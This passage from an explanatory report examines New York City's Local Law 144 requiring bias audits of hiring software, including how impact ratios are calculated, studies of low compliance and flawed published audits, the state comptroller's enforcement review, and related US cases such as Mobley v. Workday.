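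For housing, equal exposure is a better default than predicted clicks, even though people differ in what they want to see. If fewer purple people are looking for a flat, equal exposure does spend part of the landlord's budget on people with no use for the advertisement. But predictions of interest come from past clicks, which may reflect where people have felt able to live. An unwanted advertisement also does the viewer very little harm, whereas people can't apply for a flat they have never heard of.

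Ebadolahi proposes that platforms ask users which of these advertisements they want, and Imana and colleagues suggest letting people turn off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit advertisements. Either option could direct advertisements for flats to people who are looking for one, whatever their race, but only if people know about the setting and use it. Meta's paper and the reviewer's reports count impressions, not enquiries or leases, so they can't show whether the correction helped anyone find a home.

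## New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring software to obtain a bias audit every year and publish the results. Unlike Meta's settlement, which had numerical targets that a court could enforce, the law sets no targets and leaves applicants, lawyers and employers to act on the results. The city council passed it in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), no other law in the world had required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

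### Which tools the law covers

The law and the city's 2023 rules, collected in City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), apply to tools that use machine learning or similar techniques to score, classify or rank job applicants or employees up for promotion. A computer must have determined at least some of the tool's inputs and their weights. A program whose rules were all written by a person therefore needs no audit, even if it awards points for being male, which discrimination law would still forbid.

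Coverage also depends on how the employer uses the output. The law applies if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer using a résumé scorer needs an audit if it gives the score 40% of the weight and experience and a writing test 30% each, but not if it weights all three equally.

A covered employer must have had the tool audited by an independent auditor within the past year and must post a summary of the audit on its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice has to explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day the tool is used unlawfully is a separate violation.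 The vendor that built the tool has no duties under the law, though it can arrange an audit for its customers to share.

### What an auditor has to calculate

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each of seven racial and ethnic groups, and each combination of the two. Including combinations is a strength, since neither pymetrics' release tests nor Meta's system covered them.

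The city's example has 2,571 applicants, and its only ratio below 0.8 is 0.79, for the 17 Native American women. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so in a real audit they could omit this one, but they would have to give a reason and still report the group's number of applicants and selection rate.

A tool that only scores people has no selection rate, so the auditor uses the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

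| Colour | Scores |
|---|---|
| Green | 95, 91, 88, 60, 52, 45 |
| Purple | 82, 79, 74, 66, 57, 41 |

The median is 70, halfway between the sixth and seventh highest scores. Three of the six green applicants and three of the six purple ones score above it, so both scoring rates are 50% and the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews the top four, three will be green and one will be purple, which is a ratio of 0.33. The audit reports the ratio of 1.0, even though the ratio of 0.33 reflects who gets an interview.

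### Fifteen people of unknown sex

The auditor must leave out people whose race or sex is unknown and report how many there are. The city forbids auditors to replace the missing data with estimates like Meta's. In the city's example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", 50 of 92 men and 34 of 76 women score above the median. Another 15 applicants did not give their sex or race. The table shows how much they could change the result if all 15 were women and the median and the men's rate stayed the same.

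| The 15 unknown applicants | Women's scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rules require | 34 of 76 (44.7%) | 0.82 |
| Women with low scores | 34 of 91 (37.4%) | 0.69 |
| Women with high scores | 49 of 91 (53.8%) | 0.99 |

Three low-scoring women among the 15 would be enough to bring the ratio below 0.8.

The same example has much lower ratios by race, including 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women, though the groups are tiny. An employer with these results could publish them and keep using the tool. The city's guidance confirms that the law doesn't require any action based on an audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

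### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and the notices to candidates, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

The 95% of employers with a missing document were not necessarily breaking the law. Wright and colleagues give seven possible reasons for a missing document, and several are legal. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its use falls outside the definition, or may have sent its notice by email. But it may also never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, be hiding its audit, or have posted the audit where nobody can find it. An outsider can't tell which reason applies,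 a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

The compliance rate can't be calculated from the 18 audits because the number of employers using covered tools is unknown. The rate would be 18% if 100 of the 391 employers used them, but 60% if only 30 did. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or shops.

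The audits that the students found were mostly favorable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The tools may have treated groups that evenly, but employers with bad results also had a reason not to publish them. The maximum fine for using a tool all year without a published audit is $547,500, while publishing a low ratio could help someone bring a costlier discrimination claim. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may have stopped using the tool. These accounts suggest that some employers withhold unfavorable audits, which makes the published ratios a poor guide to the tools in use.

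### What 116 published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and, where stated, one type of job. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report says that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, but such software isn't necessarily subject to the law, so this figure doesn't show how many of the companies the law covers.

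More than half of the audits (53%) had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, though none of these low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone. This is consistent with Wright and colleagues' finding that only 2.3% of ratios were below 0.8, because a full audit has 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations). If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits would contain at least one. Some of the low ratios will also be due to chance, because the combined groups are often small.

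Missing data were normal. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could move each result. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x people in the audit are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

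Both figures assume that all the unknown people belong to the group. The lower one assumes that none of them was selected, and the upper one assumes that all of them were. With the lower figure, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the unknown people can't all belong to every group at once. When the researchers spread them across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%. These percentages show how many of the reported passes depend on people the auditor left out, not how many tools are biased.

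Auditors could narrow this uncertainty without asking anyone's race. They know how the tool treated applicants whose demographics are unknown, so they could publish that group's selection rate, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If 14 of the 15 people in the unknown group in the city's example had scored above the median, at most one could be a low-scoring woman. Counting her would not bring the ratio below 0.8 if the men's rate stayed the same.

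The problem of pooling data from several employers is harder to fix. About three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but the rules let an auditor combine records from different employers, even if they were hiring for different kinds of job. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed some of its own data or has never used the tool before. So a reader can rarely tell how much of an audit describes the employer that posted it. As the pymetrics records showed, pooled figures can hide large gaps at individual positions. Reports posted by the airline JetBlue, the drug company Pfizer and two other firms appeared to contain results from the same analyses of tools from one vendor, HireVue. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits.

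When an employer has too few records, the auditor can use test data, and the city sets no standards for that data. About 16% of the reports used it. One audit generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores tend to be fair to every group, however the tool treats real people. In another audit, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. These are the worst examples, but the rules did not clearly exclude them.

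In 54% of audits, at least one reported impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the correct formula. The auditors had used a benchmark other than the most selected group, often because they disagreed about which groups to include.

Some companies still made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor gave passes even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had given a fail.

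### The state checks the city's enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. This method is weak here because applicants who never receive a notice have no way of knowing they have something to complain about.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had examined 32 companies that had published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential violations involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the results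 were properly public, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

The 17 potential violations may not involve 17 different companies, and none has been tested at a hearing. A bigger concern is how the department chose the companies it checked. It took its 32 names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, where Wright's and Gerchick's teams had members, so it was checking employers that had already published something. Those employers are probably more careful than ones that had published nothing.

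The state's staff also tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 hotline. Three quarters of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers comply.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints, check that audits are renewed each year, ask the city's technology office for help and have employers demonstrate their tools. But it declined to look for violations that nobody had reported, to study why there were so few complaints or to investigate all 17 potential violations. The changes will probably improve how the department handles employers it already knows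 about, but do little about null compliance.

Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely uses it. The law lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct violations but doesn't specify how the department should look for them.

### What the city changed in 2026

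The main changes in 2026 concern the department's resources and priorities. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement across the department's work, with more money and staff. That could improve enforcement of the hiring software law, but the alert is a forecast about the department in general.

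The audit rules seem likely to stay as they are for now. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists the rules the department plans to write between July 2026 and June 2027, and none concerns hiring tools. The list is not binding, and in October the department proposed a rule on customer-service chatbots that was not on it, as Sundaram (2026) reported in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*.

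New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how algorithms, including hiring tools, affect the city's own employees. The study may produce useful evidence, but the law does not change private employers' duties.

### Other legal pressure on US developers

Local Law 144 relies on other laws to attach consequences to audit results, and federal agencies are retreating from the most relevant one. An executive order of April 2025 told them to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact liability, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. The Justice Department went further in 2026 with an opinion against the EEOC's hiring guidelines. New York's formula would still apply without those guidelines, because the city wrote it into its own rules. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 now has less to fear from federal agencies, and so has less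 reason to hide the audit but also less reason to fix the tool.

Private and state claims are still possible. New York State has written disparate impact into its human rights law. Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

The lawsuit Mobley v. Workday could matter more to developers than New York's law, because it targets a vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software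 discriminates. If the agent theory succeeds, a vendor could be liable for a tool that New York regulates only through the vendor's customers. It could also be liable for age discrimination, which a New York audit doesn't measure.

Since October 2025, California's rules have explicitly applied the state's employment discrimination law to automated tools and required employers to keep related records for four years. When an employer defends a claim, its bias testing, or lack of it, can also count as evidence. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) described growing attention from state regulators in July. California's rules give employers a reason to test even if nobody else sees the results, whereas New York's law requires publication and offers no legal protection in return.

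### Is the law worth having?

The best argument for Local Law 144 is that it created a public record of how hiring tools treat different groups. Before the law, outsiders who wanted to know how a tool treated Black women usually had to rely on the vendor's marketing or negotiate for data, as Bommasani and colleagues did with pymetrics. Now anyone can read a set of audits that use roughly the same metric. Gerchick and colleagues could criticise the audits in such detail only because employers had to publish them.

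The law may also improve what companies do internally, which researchers can't easily observe. Wright and colleagues think its most likely benefit is that employers have to pause, measure their tools and discuss whether they need them. Some employers have stopped using such tools because of the law, even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether that helps applicants depends on what replaces the software. The law doesn't require figures on human recruiters, so a candidate who sees a ratio of 0.75 can't tell whether asking to be assessed by a person would improve their chances.

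The case against the law is that it can reassure people without telling them much. An employer can often arrange its process to avoid an audit, and if it does publish one, the figures may describe other companies' applicants at a cut-off nobody uses. A careful employer that accurately reports a ratio of 0.75 takes a legal risk, while a less scrupulous one can publish nothing with few consequences. The record so far supports most of this criticism.

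Much of the criticism concerns details that the city could change. Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers file each audit in a public register before using the tool, so that the public could at least see which employers say the law applies to them. They would also require audits to report results at the thresholds employers actually use.

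Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio. This would strengthen the law, but under the present rules an employer could meet the minimum by pooling its data with other companies' or by leaving out applicants whose race or sex is unknown. The city would do better to correct how the ratio is measured first. It would also have to set a minimum number of decisions per group, like the one in the bank's written requirement.
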